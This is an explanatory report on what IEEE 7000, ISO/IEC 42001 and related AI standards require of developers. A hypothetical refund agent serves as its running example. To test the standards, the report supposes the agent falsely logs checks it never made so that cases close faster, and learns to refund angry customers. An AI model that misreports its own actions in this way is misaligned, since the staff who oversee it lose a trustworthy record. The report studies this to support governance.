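# What IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards require of AI developers

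## The standards and what it means to conform to them

IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 are international standards for organisations that build or use technology, including AI developers. IEEE 7000, from 2021, contains a design method called value-based engineering, in which an organisation identifies the values of the people a system affects and derives the system's requirements from those values. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to govern its AI work, together called an AI management system. Several narrower companion documents cover risk, impact assessment, transparency, bias, fail-safe design and simulated empathy.

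An organisation that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability", according to the standard's introduction (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023). How much that evidence is worth to someone worried about AI safety depends on whether a developer could do everything in the text without ever checking if its system deceives people, competently pursues the wrong goal, or can't be stopped in time.

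### Who writes standards and when they bind

A technical standard is a document of rules or guidelines for repeated use. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) issue many standards jointly. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), a standard must also be based on consensus and approved by a recognised body. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, which take part through technical committees. Their joint subcommittee on AI prepared ISO/IEC 42001. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, relies on individual volunteers, who need not be members. In the notices at the front of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle management — Part 7000* (2022), the ISO edition of IEEE 7000, IEEE states that it does not independently test or verify the information in its standards or the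 soundness of the judgments in them. A standard therefore records what its writers could agree on, and their agreement alone is not evidence that the method works.

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists, but a law or contract can create that obligation by referring to it, as ISO and IEC state in their drafting rules. IEEE calls the use of its standards "wholly voluntary" and warns that complying with one does not amount to complying with the law. If a customer's purchase agreement requires a developer to conform to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a lapse in conformity is a breach of contract.

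The European Union's AI Act gives standards legal effect without making them compulsory. The Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples. The European Commission requests a standard from one or more of three European bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), reviews the result and, if it approves, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. As the Commission explained in its request to the standards bodies, authorities then presume that a high-risk system which conforms to the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but they then have to show their compliance some other way.

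The first such standard on quality management for high-risk AI is EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October. ISO/IEC 42001 has a different status. CEN approved it as a European standard on 13 March 2026, reproducing the ISO/IEC text "without any modification". The approval obliges the national standards bodies of CEN's member countries to adopt the text, but it creates no presumption of legal conformity, which depends on a reference in the Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not necessarily establish compliance with any part of the AI Act.

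Who sits on a standards committee matters more once its text carries legal weight. On 27 November 2026 the EU Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this issue with the Commission and asked it to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What "shall" commits a developer to

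To conform to a standard is to meet its requirements. ISO and IEC committees write "shall" for a requirement, which allows no deviation if the organisation wants to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out other courses of action. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses a possibility. ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national statute, so it does not mark a requirement of the standard itself. IEEE has its own editorial rules but uses "shall", "should" and "may" in the same senses.

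Many requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 oblige an organisation to determine, assess or document something, but leave the answer to the organisation. An example is "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue." A developer meets this requirement if it considers the matter and concludes that climate change is irrelevant to its chatbot, but not if it never considers the matter.

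ISO/IEC 42001 defines a "requirement" as any need or expectation that is stated, implied by custom or obligatory. This broad sense applies when an organisation has to determine the "requirements" of its customers. Elsewhere in this report, a requirement is a sentence containing "shall".

Standards also separate normative from informative text. Normative text sets the scope or contains provisions, and informative text helps the reader understand or gives background. Provisions include recommendations and permissions as well as requirements, so normative text is not always mandatory. Of the four annexes in ISO/IEC 42001, A and B are normative. Annex A lists reference controls (a control is any measure that changes a risk), and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. An organisation only has to compare its own controls with the list and consider the guidance, and it can leave out a listed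 control if it justifies the omission. Annex C, on possible objectives and sources of risk, and Annex D, on use in different sectors, are informative.

Advice in a standard can still matter in court. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in a German bulletin on workplace safety and standardisation, pointed out that after an accident or a dispute, a judge might decide that a company knew the non-binding content and should have followed it. An auditor checking conformity, however, can rely only on the "shall" sentences.

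A product standard specifies how a finished product must perform, while a process standard specifies what an organisation must do and record, and leaves the product's performance open. ISO/IEC prefer performance requirements wherever possible, and they usually want tests on the final product rather than rules about manufacture. The drafting rules use a table as an example. "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a poor requirement because it dictates a design; a better one sets criteria for stability and strength that any table can be tested against. ISO/IEC allow exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, where an inspector may need to see how the maker built the vessel.

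IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both process standards, so two developers could follow either one faithfully, ship systems with very different error rates, and both conform. This is partly because the standards apply to organisations of every kind, so a common pass mark for all their products would make little sense. Another difficulty comes from the drafting rules. Requirements must be objectively verifiable, which excludes phrases like "sufficiently strong", and a committee may not specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A committee would therefore struggle to write "the system shall not deceive its users" as a product requirement, because a test can detect deception but cannot rule it out. A rule that the developer shall assess risks is much easier to verify, because an auditor can check that the assessment took place, although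 it is harder to check that it found all the risks.

### The documents and their current editions

The table gives the year in each standard's official number. For IEEE standards, this is the year of approval, so publication sometimes comes the following year.

| Document | Year | Subject | Can one be certified to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 (ISO edition: ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000) | 2021 (ISO edition 2022) | Addressing ethical values during system design | An organisation can claim conformity; IEEE's catalogue entry names no certification scheme |
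| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | AI management system | Yes; the certificate covers the management system |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | AI risk management | No, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | AI system impact assessment | No, guidance only |
| IEEE 7001 | 2021 | Transparency of autonomous systems | No scheme in the catalogue entry |
| IEEE 7003 | 2024 | Algorithmic bias | No scheme in the catalogue entry |
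| IEEE 7009 | 2024 | Fail-safe design | No scheme in the catalogue entry |
| IEEE 7014 | 2024 | Emulated empathy | No scheme in the catalogue entry |

All the editions in the table are current as of December 2026. IEEE (2021) lists IEEE 7000 as active, with no revision under way, and IEEE reviews each of its standards at least every ten years. Only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established certification market. An organisation seeking certification must implement the standard's clauses, as IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* (2024) explains.

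The two guidance documents give more detail on tasks that ISO/IEC 42001 requires but describes only briefly. ISO/IEC 23894 follows the clause structure of ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, and adds advice specific to AI, according to the OECD's policy catalogue entry *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026). ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers how to identify and document effects on individuals, groups and society, with assessments at stages from design to monitoring after release.

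The transparency standard is the closest of the IEEE standards to a product standard. IEEE (2022) describes it as a set of "measurable, testable levels of transparency", which an assessor can use to grade a particular system. The bias standard, as IEEE (2025) summarises it, includes criteria for choosing validation data and guidelines on stating the limits within which an algorithm is fit for use. IEEE 7009 covers mechanisms that bring a system to a safe state when something goes wrong. An undated description of its scope, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The catalogue entry by IEEE (2024) no longer mentions certifying. IEEE 7014 covers systems that imitate human empathy. In February 2026, IEEE (2026) approved a related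 recommended practice, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI products that companies market as companions, assistants or agents.

IEEE 7000 is the oldest of these standards and took five years to write. IEEE authorised the project on 30 June 2016. *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2022), published in Technology and Society by Sarah Spiekermann, the working group's vice-chair, recounts that the group started from Spiekermann's textbook on ethical IT design, had a first draft in the summer of 2017, and later answered over a thousand comments from three ballots. The seventh draft was approved on 16 June 2021, with 93% of the 77 voting experts in favour. In an early decision that bears directly on AI safety, the group chose not to make the standard primarily about "better AI" or ethical algorithms, because that would have narrowed its mission considerably. IEEE 7000 therefore applies to any product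 or service, including AI, and its abstract states that it does not give specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy.

### A refund agent and three ways it can fail

Abstract duties are easier to judge against a concrete system, so this report uses an invented example throughout. An online shop uses an AI agent to answer its customers. The agent is a language model with tools for reading incoming messages, looking up orders and delivery records, writing replies, and issuing refunds without prior approval. A small software company developed it on top of a model licensed from a larger laboratory. The shop's support staff handle the cases the agent passes on. The agent does not resemble the AI Act's usual examples of high-risk systems, so its developer would most likely adopt these standards by choice or because the shop's contract required it.

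Deception here means behaviour by an AI system that leads people to false beliefs about its actions, knowledge or aims in a way that serves a goal it pursues. Suppose training rewarded an AI agent for closing cases quickly. It learns to write "return parcel confirmed" in the case log without querying the warehouse, because confirmed cases close sooner. Staff who read the log then believe the agent checked. If the agent had queried the warehouse and accurately recorded a wrong answer, the log would also be false, but that would be an error, not deception.

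In misgeneralization, a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training was meant to teach. Suppose a developer wants an agent to refund customers who are owed money. Nearly all the complaints in the training data came from honest customers, so "refund those who are owed money" and "refund those who sound upset" led to the same behaviour, and the agent learned the second. After launch, fraudsters discover that angry messages get them refunds. The agent still finds the order, writes a courteous reply and operates the payment tool correctly, but it is pursuing the wrong goal. If the agent instead failed when someone wrote to it in Portuguese, that would be a capability problem, which ordinary testing finds more easily because the output looks bad.

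Loss of oversight means people can no longer see, correct or stop what an AI system does in time to affect the outcome. Suppose the agent issues several thousand refunds over a sale weekend. The log records the amounts but not the reasons, staff review a sample on Monday morning, and the only person with authority to suspend the payment tool is on leave. The refunds may all be justified, but if they were not, nobody could have intervened before the money was gone.

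The failures can make one another worse. A false log entry is deception, and it also hides the fraud from the people whose job is to notice it.

### Grading how far a standard reaches

Each failure falls into one of three grades, depending on how far the text of a standard obliges a developer to look for it. A failure is *named* if the text mentions it. It is *covered by a general duty* if the text does not mention it but a competent developer would have to look for it to meet a broader requirement. It is *not required* if a developer could conform fully without looking for it.

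ISO/IEC 42001 explicitly mentions climate change. It covers customers who lie to get refunds under a general duty to assess the consequences of "foreseeable misuse" of AI systems, because any competent assessment of an AI agent that handles refunds would consider fraud. The standard does not require an organisation to compare its agent with a rival shop's.

When a standard mentions a topic in a sentence with "shall", the developer has to act on it to conform. A mention in an informative annex is only a prompt, which the developer can ignore and still conform. So a grade of "named" has to come with a note of where the mention appears.

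The middle grade will cause the most argument because it depends on what one expects of a competent person following a standard, and that expectation changes over time. When IEEE 7000 was approved in June 2021, few engineers would have asked whether a customer-service program might write false entries in its own log to close cases faster. An engineer who builds an agent on a language model in late 2026 has much less excuse for not asking. The same general duty can therefore cover more than it did, with no change to the text, but only for developers who keep up with the research. An auditor who is no better informed than the developer may accept an assessment that misses the same risks.

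## Finding and ranking what stakeholders value

In the first half of IEEE 7000, an organisation finds and ranks values before it writes any requirements. A value that nobody raises at this stage, or that management ranks near the bottom, has little chance of shaping the product.

### The organisation and its Value Lead

The introduction to IEEE 7000 lists five favourable conditions: the organisation is ready to involve many kinds of stakeholders, runs its projects openly, commits itself to quality, has leaders who are dedicated to ethical values, and sets aside enough time and money for ethical requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), who both belonged to the working group, write in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* that these conditions "must" be met. The wording the group agreed on is softer. In the text published by ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), the standard "can be more easily applied"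 where such policies exist, and a notice states that the introduction is not part of the standard. A developer whose board takes no interest in ethics can therefore still conform if it meets the requirements in the later clauses.

A Value Lead guides the project through the process. This person needs to run workshops, know in technical detail what privacy or transparency involves, and understand enough moral philosophy to apply it. The whole team and its managers share responsibility for ethics with the Value Lead. Few people have the training for the role, as Spiekermann and Winkler conceded in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), written before the working group finished the standard. They preferred a permanent team member to a consultant who leaves after the first release, and suggested the product manager as one candidate. That choice is risky because the Value Lead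 has wide discretion over how to interpret what stakeholders say, and a product manager has an incentive to protect the product roadmap.

### The concept of operations and the context of use

The team then drafts a concept of operations, a broad outline of how the organisation assumes or intends the system to work. It covers the main components, the data flows, the outside systems it connects to, the stakeholders and the setting. Spiekermann and Winkler want the team to visit that setting where possible, and to imagine what it would look like if the product had a large market share. They give the example of a household robot programmed always to tell the truth, a rule that sounds harmless but would make the robot reveal where the family is hiding a dissident if an oppressive regime's police came to the door.

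Outside suppliers belong in the analysis too, because if a cloud provider leaks patients' data, the patients will blame the medical service they signed up with. The 2020 paper therefore recommends including at least the direct partners and checking whether the developer can access the parts of their systems it depends on. A small company that builds on a licensed language model may well lack that access.

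The method works best when the context is known. The standard's examples of suitable systems include an AI chat system for medical advice or language teaching, but it "can be less usable" for a generic camera system or computer chip. A laboratory training a general-purpose model is more like the chip maker. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend starting the analysis no later than when someone trains or adapts the technology for a particular industry. They cite Google's Project Maven, in which engineers were unpleasantly surprised to learn that their generic computer vision was meant for military use.

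This step often fails because the organisation has already fixed the product's purpose. In the main case study, a telemedicine start-up planned to refer patients to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. A year into the project, stakeholders' answers suggested that the ratings would create competition and distrust among doctors. The chief executive was unwilling to accept this. He spent another year negotiating with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and then dropped the ratings. This is only one case, reported by the people who developed the method, but the stakeholders did identify the problem that later led the company to abandon the feature. An outsider can look for the same failure by comparing the concept of operations from before and after stakeholders were consulted. If dozens of objections left it unchanged, the purpose was probably never open to discussion.

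### Choosing whom to ask

Direct stakeholders use or buy the system. Indirect stakeholders are affected by it but rarely or never use it. For the telemedicine service, the direct group included students who might want a sick note on exam day, and the indirect group included young doctors not yet well enough known to earn a good rating. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend inviting critics of the product, such as campaigning organisations, and people from each region where the company will sell it. They say the conversation should follow conditions they take from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, under which everyone takes part equally, may question any claim, and can speak freely about their attitudes and needs.

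The people with the most to lose are often the hardest to recruit. They may not know the product exists, and a campaigning group may want payment or refuse to let its name be used. Warning signs are a participant list of only users and buyers, team members who answer on behalf of absent groups, and meeting minutes that record no disagreement.

### Three questions, and sometimes a fourth

The stakeholder representatives and the project team answer three questions, each from a different moral theory:

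- *Utilitarianism* judges actions by their consequences. Which human, social, economic or other values would the system affect, for better or worse, if people used it at scale?
- *Virtue ethics* is concerned with character. What would widespread use do to the character of the people affected in the long run?
- *Duty ethics* is concerned with principles people ought to follow. Which of the team's personal maxims or value priorities does the system affect that are important enough to preserve in society?

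In the telemedicine case, the utilitarian question produced the most ideas and the virtue question the most original ones, such as the idea that doctors might become greedy if they rated one another. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) likewise found that the three theories brought out more varied values across three products.

A fourth question comes from the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the place where people will use the system. Spiekermann and Winkler treated this question as compulsory in 2020. In 2022 they wrote that the standard encourages it where the local culture has an ethical orientation that the other three theories miss.

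Even good questions can produce answers that no one acts on. In a dissertation on this kind of elicitation, Bednar observed that participants stayed optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored their own written arguments against it. A reviewer can detect this by checking whether the harms in the workshop notes also appear in the summary for management.

### The fashion-shop exercise

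The Value Lead is also supposed to keep ready-made lists of values away from participants at this stage, because a list may steer them. The evidence offered is an exercise at the Vienna University of Economics and Business in which students analysed an indoor location-tracking system meant to help older customers in a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list of values that included privacy, named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. Another group had no list but went to the shop and talked to the customers. It concluded that the most important value the system could offer was helpfulness, such as getting a sales assistant quickly, and that privacy became secondary for these customers if they got real help in return for their location data. *From Value-lists to Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann, 2021) gives the same account but calls the value "Help".

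The exercise shows that a team working from a list can miss what customers care about most. It cannot show that the list was the cause, because the students who found helpfulness had also met the customers, and the visit alone might explain the result. Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups, one with a list and a visit and one with neither. Both accounts omit the number of students and how their answers were scored, so the exercise is better read as a teaching example that supports visiting the shop than as an experiment.

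The customers' answer also leaves some questions open. They compared a benefit they could picture with a loss of privacy that might come much later. The story also leaves out shop staff, whose movements such a system might reveal too.

### Core values, value qualities and value dispositions

People answer the questions in ordinary language, so the team needs a way to organise their answers. The standard uses three layers, which Spiekermann and Winkler derive from *Formalism in Ethics and Non-Formal Ethics of Values* by the German philosopher Max Scheler.

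A core value is central to the system in its context, and people usually want it for its own sake. A value quality, which the standard calls a "value demonstrator", is a concrete way that using the system serves or undermines the core value. A value disposition is a feature of the system that makes a value more or less likely to appear. In the fashion shop, helpfulness is the core value, quick access to a sales assistant is a value quality, and a big green help button in the app is a value disposition.

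Engineers can build only the dispositions, not the values themselves. In Scheler's scheme, a shop app with a button for calling an assistant is a "bearer" of helpfulness, which becomes real when a customer presses the button and someone comes. If the shop has too few assistants, nobody comes and the value isn't realized, even though the button works. The scheme is useful in practice because a team cannot tick off "helpfulness" merely because a feature exists.

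### Grouping the answers and filling the gaps

The Value Lead reads the answers and extracts the values. One participant in the telemedicine case worried that patients might lie to a doctor on video to get a quick sick note, and asked whether this encouraged a lack of accountability. The participant named accountability, but the analyst had to supply "honesty". Other participants talked about control over health data, data security and staying anonymous. The analyst treated these as qualities of one core value, privacy.

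One way to decide which values are core is to count how often people mention them. Spiekermann and Winkler did this, but warned that frequent values can hide more essential ones, so the Value Lead should rely on judgment and then ask the stakeholders whether the groups are right. This depends heavily on one person's judgment, but a record that links each original remark to a group lets others see that person's choices. Remarks that fit no group deserve a second look.

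The team next uses law and philosophy to add aspects of each core value that participants missed. For example, participants who worry about privacy rarely think of data portability or data quality, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers both. This step is harder for values that no statute spells out, and the result then depends on which literature the Value Lead knows.

### Ranking by seven criteria

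Spiekermann and Winkler quote seven criteria from the standard for setting priorities:

- Stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm.
- The organisation does not use people merely as a means.
- Its leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities under their own personal maxims.
- It respects any ethical principles it has already published.
- It can commit to the priorities in its business mission.
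- It preserves the environment as far as possible.
- It considers existing ethical guidelines.

The criteria on using people as a means and on personal maxims come from Immanuel Kant's duty ethics. Of the seven criteria, only the one on the environment favours a particular value. The criteria test a finished ranking, and several different rankings of the same values could pass.

According to the standard's overview, top management evaluates how important each value is to the system, and the organisation then checks the result against legal expectations and international ethical guidelines. Spiekermann and Winkler describe executives and stakeholder representatives ranking the values together, and in 2020 they recommended that executives not settle the order by "brute force" without the representatives' true consent. The quoted criteria are weaker than this recommendation because stakeholders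 only have to agree that the *system* is good for society, which they can do while objecting to the order of the values.

The legal check can overturn the stakeholders' ranking. In Spiekermann's 2021 account of the fashion shop, it puts privacy back ahead of help. In the more cautious 2022 version, privacy might move ahead of helpfulness, or at least rank high enough for the system to comply with the law. Limiting the customers' preference in this way seems right, since others will also be tracked.

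Managers can still choose the order that suits the business. For the telemedicine start-up, the researchers recommended putting knowledge first and turning the platform into a place where doctors help one another with difficult cases. The chief executive put equality first, so that any patient, insured or not, could find a good specialist. This was a respectable choice and he may well have believed in it, but it also needed less infrastructure and stayed close to the product he had planned. The ranking alone doesn't show which of these reasons decided it. Spiekermann and Winkler quote Scheler's remark that we "tend to adjust our value judgments" to what we already want and do, and the criterion about the business mission allows managers to do this.

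Typical warning signs are a ranking that matches the old business plan, or one that puts every expensive value last. The proposed safeguards are having named executives sign the priorities, publishing them in a mission statement and collecting feedback after launch. The proposal also calls for dropping the product to be a real option. A company that has used the method many times without ever dropping or reshaping a product should probably examine why.

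### Objections to the method

Much of this builds on value sensitive design, an older method developed by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes three kinds of investigation that a team repeats as needed: conceptual work on stakeholders and values, empirical work such as interviews and prototype tests, and technical work on what a technology makes possible. IEEE 7000 keeps the indirect stakeholders and the conceptual analysis, but adds a set order of steps, specific moral theories, and a ranking that management has to take responsibility for. Value sensitive design usually tries to balance conflicting values rather than rank them, and it commits to no single ethical theory. It also offers a starting list of values, including privacy, trust, courtesy and calmness, which *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*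 reproduces. IEEE 7000 covers "typical ethical values" in an informative annex. Its fixed order helps a company show an auditor what it did, but is little evidence that the resulting values are better.

Critics of value sensitive design question whether what people say they want is a value. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* notes that some writers have counted morning tea and a walk in the woods as values, and argues that only moral values should override other considerations. A related objection is that designers follow what stakeholders value without asking whether stakeholders *ought* to value it, which *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists as one of the method's main challenges. Defenders, including *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, reply that values are more than preferences, but the usual definition of a value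 as what people "consider important in life" does not clearly separate the two.

IEEE 7000 is less open to this objection, because its questions come from moral theories and the ranking must satisfy Kantian criteria and pass a legal check. These steps filter out some bad answers but do not establish that the remaining ones are right. The standard states that its processes "do not prescribe what is ethical and what is unethical" and that the outcome depends on the moral capabilities of the people using them.

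Another objection is that utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics all belong to the Western canon. Spiekermann and Winkler answer that Confucian and Buddhist traditions also have ideals of good character, that every culture has duties its members value, and that the fourth question covers whatever the others leave out. This is a fair defense of the questions, but it does not help people who were not invited to answer them, and management still ranks the answers of those who were.

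Scheler held that values exist independently of anyone's opinion, much as geometric principles do. Few engineering teams will want to accept this, and they mostly don't have to. Security engineers already distinguish security from confidentiality, integrity and availability, and distinguish all of these from encryption, without any theory of what values are. Scheler's metaphysics matters only when someone uses his hierarchy of values to settle a conflict. Spiekermann and Winkler do this when they place respect above efficiency, on the grounds that one can always ask what efficiency is good for. The seven criteria do not mention the hierarchy, so a developer can use the three layers without it.

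### A ranked list for the refund agent

The refund agent's developer appoints a Value Lead, who spends two days with the shop's support staff and a morning in the returns warehouse. The shop has already advertised refunds within minutes, so the Value Lead records that this part of the purpose is already decided. The workshop includes customers (one of whom the shop once wrongly refused a refund), support staff, a warehouse worker and a courier. Fraudsters are not invited, so a fraud analyst from the payment company explains what they do.

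In answer to the utilitarian question, stakeholders often mention getting money back quickly. The courier adds that if the agent believes every customer who says a parcel never arrived, the missing parcels will count against the drivers. Asked about character, a warehouse worker expects customers to learn that shouting works. Asked about duties, one support worker insists that nobody should claim to have checked something they haven't. No one else mentions this, so honesty would have been dropped if values were ranked by a simple count. The Value Lead keeps it as a core value because every other record in the shop depends on it.

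The shop's director first ranks helpfulness highest and privacy lowest. The courier and the support staff object that fast refunds on doubtful claims harm people who did nothing wrong, and the director concedes. After the legal check, privacy ranks above helpfulness.

| Rank | Core value | Value qualities | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty | The agent reports only checks it has made; its log matches its actions | One support worker |
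| 2 | Fairness | The same evidence gets the same result, whatever the customer's tone; drivers take no blame without evidence | Courier, warehouse worker, wrongly refused customer |
| 3 | Accountability | Staff can find out why the agent paid or refused; a named person can reverse the decision | Support staff |
| 4 | Privacy | The agent uses order histories only for the case at hand; customers can see their data | Customers, completed from data protection law |
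| 5 | Helpfulness | Customers get a quick, clear reply and fast payment of money they are owed | Nearly everyone |

Under this ranking, a furious customer with thin evidence waits while someone checks the delivery record, even though the shop promised a refund within minutes. If the courier and that one support worker had not taken part, the director's original ranking might also have met all seven criteria, with privacy moved up but honesty left out.

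## Turning values into system requirements

Engineers cannot build a system directly from a ranked list of values such as fairness, so in the second half of IEEE 7000 the team rewrites each value as requirements, works out what could stop the system from meeting them, and designs measures against those threats. The team numbers each step in a Value Register so that readers can trace any design decision back to the value behind it.

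### Ethical value requirements

For each pair of a core value and one of its value qualities, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements. Spiekermann and Winkler quote the standard's definition of such a requirement as an "organizational or technical requirement catering to values" that the earlier analysis identified as relevant. For informed consent, a quality of privacy, they suggest requiring that users can consent easily, based on information that is instantly accessible and understandable to a layperson.

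Vaguely worded requirements make it easy to comply in name only. In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler complained of European firms that obtain "informed consent" with long legal texts, or with forms that cover half the screen until the user agrees. They therefore recommend that the organisation agree on a minimum threshold for each requirement with its stakeholders and later test the system against it.

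There is little research on how to turn abstract values into concrete requirements well. According to *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (2026), this step "remains challenging", and a recent systematic review found only two studies that considered it. For privacy, a team can at least use Hoepman's general design strategies, which Colesky and colleagues divided into tactics for following EU data protection law.

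Stakeholders check the ethical value requirements before engineers derive system requirements from them. The Art of Service's *IEEE 7000*, a compliance vendor's paraphrased list of the standard's tasks, gives this order. The order makes sense because a courier can judge whether "drivers take no blame without evidence" captures the complaint, but probably can't judge a database rule.

### Organisational measures, risk-based design and impact assessment

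The team can then take one of three paths for each requirement.

*Organisational measures* are steps managers can take without changing the technology. In the telemedicine case, all five example requirements for equality were organisational. The start-up had to find specialists willing to treat poor patients at an affordable price, since a database of excellent doctors who turned those patients away would have been useless.

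*Standard risk-based design* suits most technical requirements. The team identifies the threats that could leave a requirement unfulfilled, and the engineers choose a control against each one. In the overview published by ISO/IEC/IEEE, controls include organisational policies and procedures as well as system requirements, so a technical threat can lead to a new rule for staff. Ethical requirements kept on a separate list are easy to postpone. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend putting them into the same prototype as the ordinary functional requirements.

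*Impact assessment*, for which ISO/IEC 42005 gives AI-specific guidance, is more thorough. The team asks how failing to meet the requirement would affect each group of stakeholders, and uses the answer to decide how much protection the requirement needs. The team then examines the threats, chooses between stricter and looser controls, and documents the remaining risk. Security engineers can sometimes calculate the probability of an attack, but this is much harder for threats to social values. The 2020 paper instead relies on a judgment of whether each threat is realistic. Impact assessment can be expensive because the team may have to rebuild components from scratch if they weren't designed with these risks in mind.

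The choice of path depends first on whether managers can meet the requirement without technical changes, and then on the stakes. Spiekermann and Winkler reserve impact assessment for critical values such as health or security, for particularly risky systems, and for when a regulator demands it. Their 2020 version applies the test to each requirement separately, so one product can use all three paths. In that version, a likely breach of a legally recognised value or likely harm to someone's life or health triggers an impact assessment.

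The developer makes this choice, and impact assessment is the most expensive option. These triggers are also poorly suited to harm that is small for each person but very widespread. A chatbot whose misleading answers cost a million customers two euros each might well get the lighter treatment.

### The fairness chain for the refund agent

The developer numbers fairness 2 because it ranks second. Under it, quality 2.1 is that the same evidence gets the same result, whatever the customer's tone. Requirement 2.1.1 follows: "When two messages make the same claim about the same order and differ only in tone, the agent reaches the same decision."

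To test this, support staff write 1,000 pairs of messages, with one polite and one furious message in each pair. The customer whom the shop once wrongly refused wants no differences. The developer doubts that any language model can manage that, and they settle on a maximum of ten. The Value Lead then notices that an agent that refused every claim would score perfectly. The entry therefore needs a cross-reference to a requirement under helpfulness that the agent pay customers what they are owed.

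The developer uses standard risk-based design because a staff policy cannot fix how a model weighs evidence, and nobody's life or health is at stake. The team finds two realistic threats. The model may treat a customer's anger as evidence, or the delivery lookup may time out and leave the agent to decide based only on what the customer says.

The developer counters the first threat by splitting the task into two steps. One step turns the message into a form with the order number, the item and the alleged fault. Another makes the decision from the form and the shop's records, without seeing the message. To counter the second threat, the payment tool rejects any refund that lacks a successful lookup from the same case, and passes the case to staff.

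Both controls leave some risk. A language model also fills in the form, and it may record a furious customer as "certain the parcel never came" but a polite one as only "thinking" so. The courier's record may be wrong, and staff too may give in to shouting. Spiekermann and Winkler mention documenting the remaining risk only for impact assessments, but the developer documents it here too because this takes only two lines.

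| Field | Complete entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Value chain | 2 Fairness; 2.1 Same evidence, same result, whatever the tone | Fairness |
| Origin | Warehouse worker and wrongly refused customer; link to workshop notes | Stakeholders |
| Ethical value requirement | 2.1.1 Messages that differ only in tone lead to the same decision (see also helpfulness) | The agent treats customers appropriately |
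| Threshold | Different decisions in at most 10 of 1,000 test pairs, before every release | None |
| Threat 1 | The model treats anger as evidence | Bias |
| Control 1 | The deciding step sees only the form and the records | The prompt tells the agent to be fair |
| Threat 2 | The lookup fails and the agent relies on the customer's word | None |
| Control 2 | The payment tool rejects refunds without a lookup; staff take over | None |
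| Remaining risk | Tone leaks into the form; courier records are wrong; staff favour loud customers | Low |
| Test result | 7 of 1,000 pairs differed in the first release | Tested, OK |
| Who signed | Shop's director (priority); lead engineer (remaining risk) | Project team |

No test could show that the agent had broken the requirement as written in the right-hand column, though nothing there is false and a busy team could easily write it. Even the example register in the 2020 paper contains words like "appropriate" and "systematic", which is why its thresholds matter so much. The strong entry has limits too, since seven differences in a sample give only an estimate of the rate among real customers.

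### Sign-offs, validation and surprises

The transparency management process runs alongside this work. The working group adapted it from the information management process in two general engineering standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 and 15288, and added more open communication with stakeholders. In the 2020 account, the register records who took part and where they disagreed. Engineers put their names to the risks they accept, as executives do to the priorities they endorse.

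Spiekermann and Winkler contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to build the misleading emissions software, and when. They add that if nobody will sign a decision, the team should probably rethink it. But signing also gives engineers a reason to rate a known risk "low", because a signed note about it could be used against them after an accident.

The mission statement is meant to be public, but the register is mainly for project managers and auditors, so outsiders see less than auditors do. The Art of Service's list also includes sharing information about the system's ethical content and using a document called the "Case for Ethics" to tell people what records exist. The standard's annex on that document is informative, meaning it sets no requirements.

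Validation starts before release, when engineers check that the design contains the features meant to support each value. Once people use the system, the organisation checks whether the values appear in practice. This later check is harder, because one user may appreciate a system's transparency while another doesn't notice it. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend collecting people's stories and experiences rather than relying on ratings alone.

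If an expected benefit does not appear, or an unexpected effect occurs, the team records this and repeats part of the analysis. If the effect relates to an existing core value, the team writes new ethical value requirements. If it reveals a core value that everyone had missed, the team returns to the ranking step to include that value.

Two months after launch, the shop notices that some rural customers wait four days for refunds. Their local couriers have no online records, so every lookup fails and the payment tool sends every claim to staff. The control that protected fairness is now unfair to these customers. Value quality 2.2 already covers the drivers, so the developer adds 2.3, which requires that a customer's wait not depend on which courier serves the address, and sets a limit of one working day. An organisational measure is enough here, so a member of staff phones the local couriers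 every morning.

### What conformity means and which records prove it

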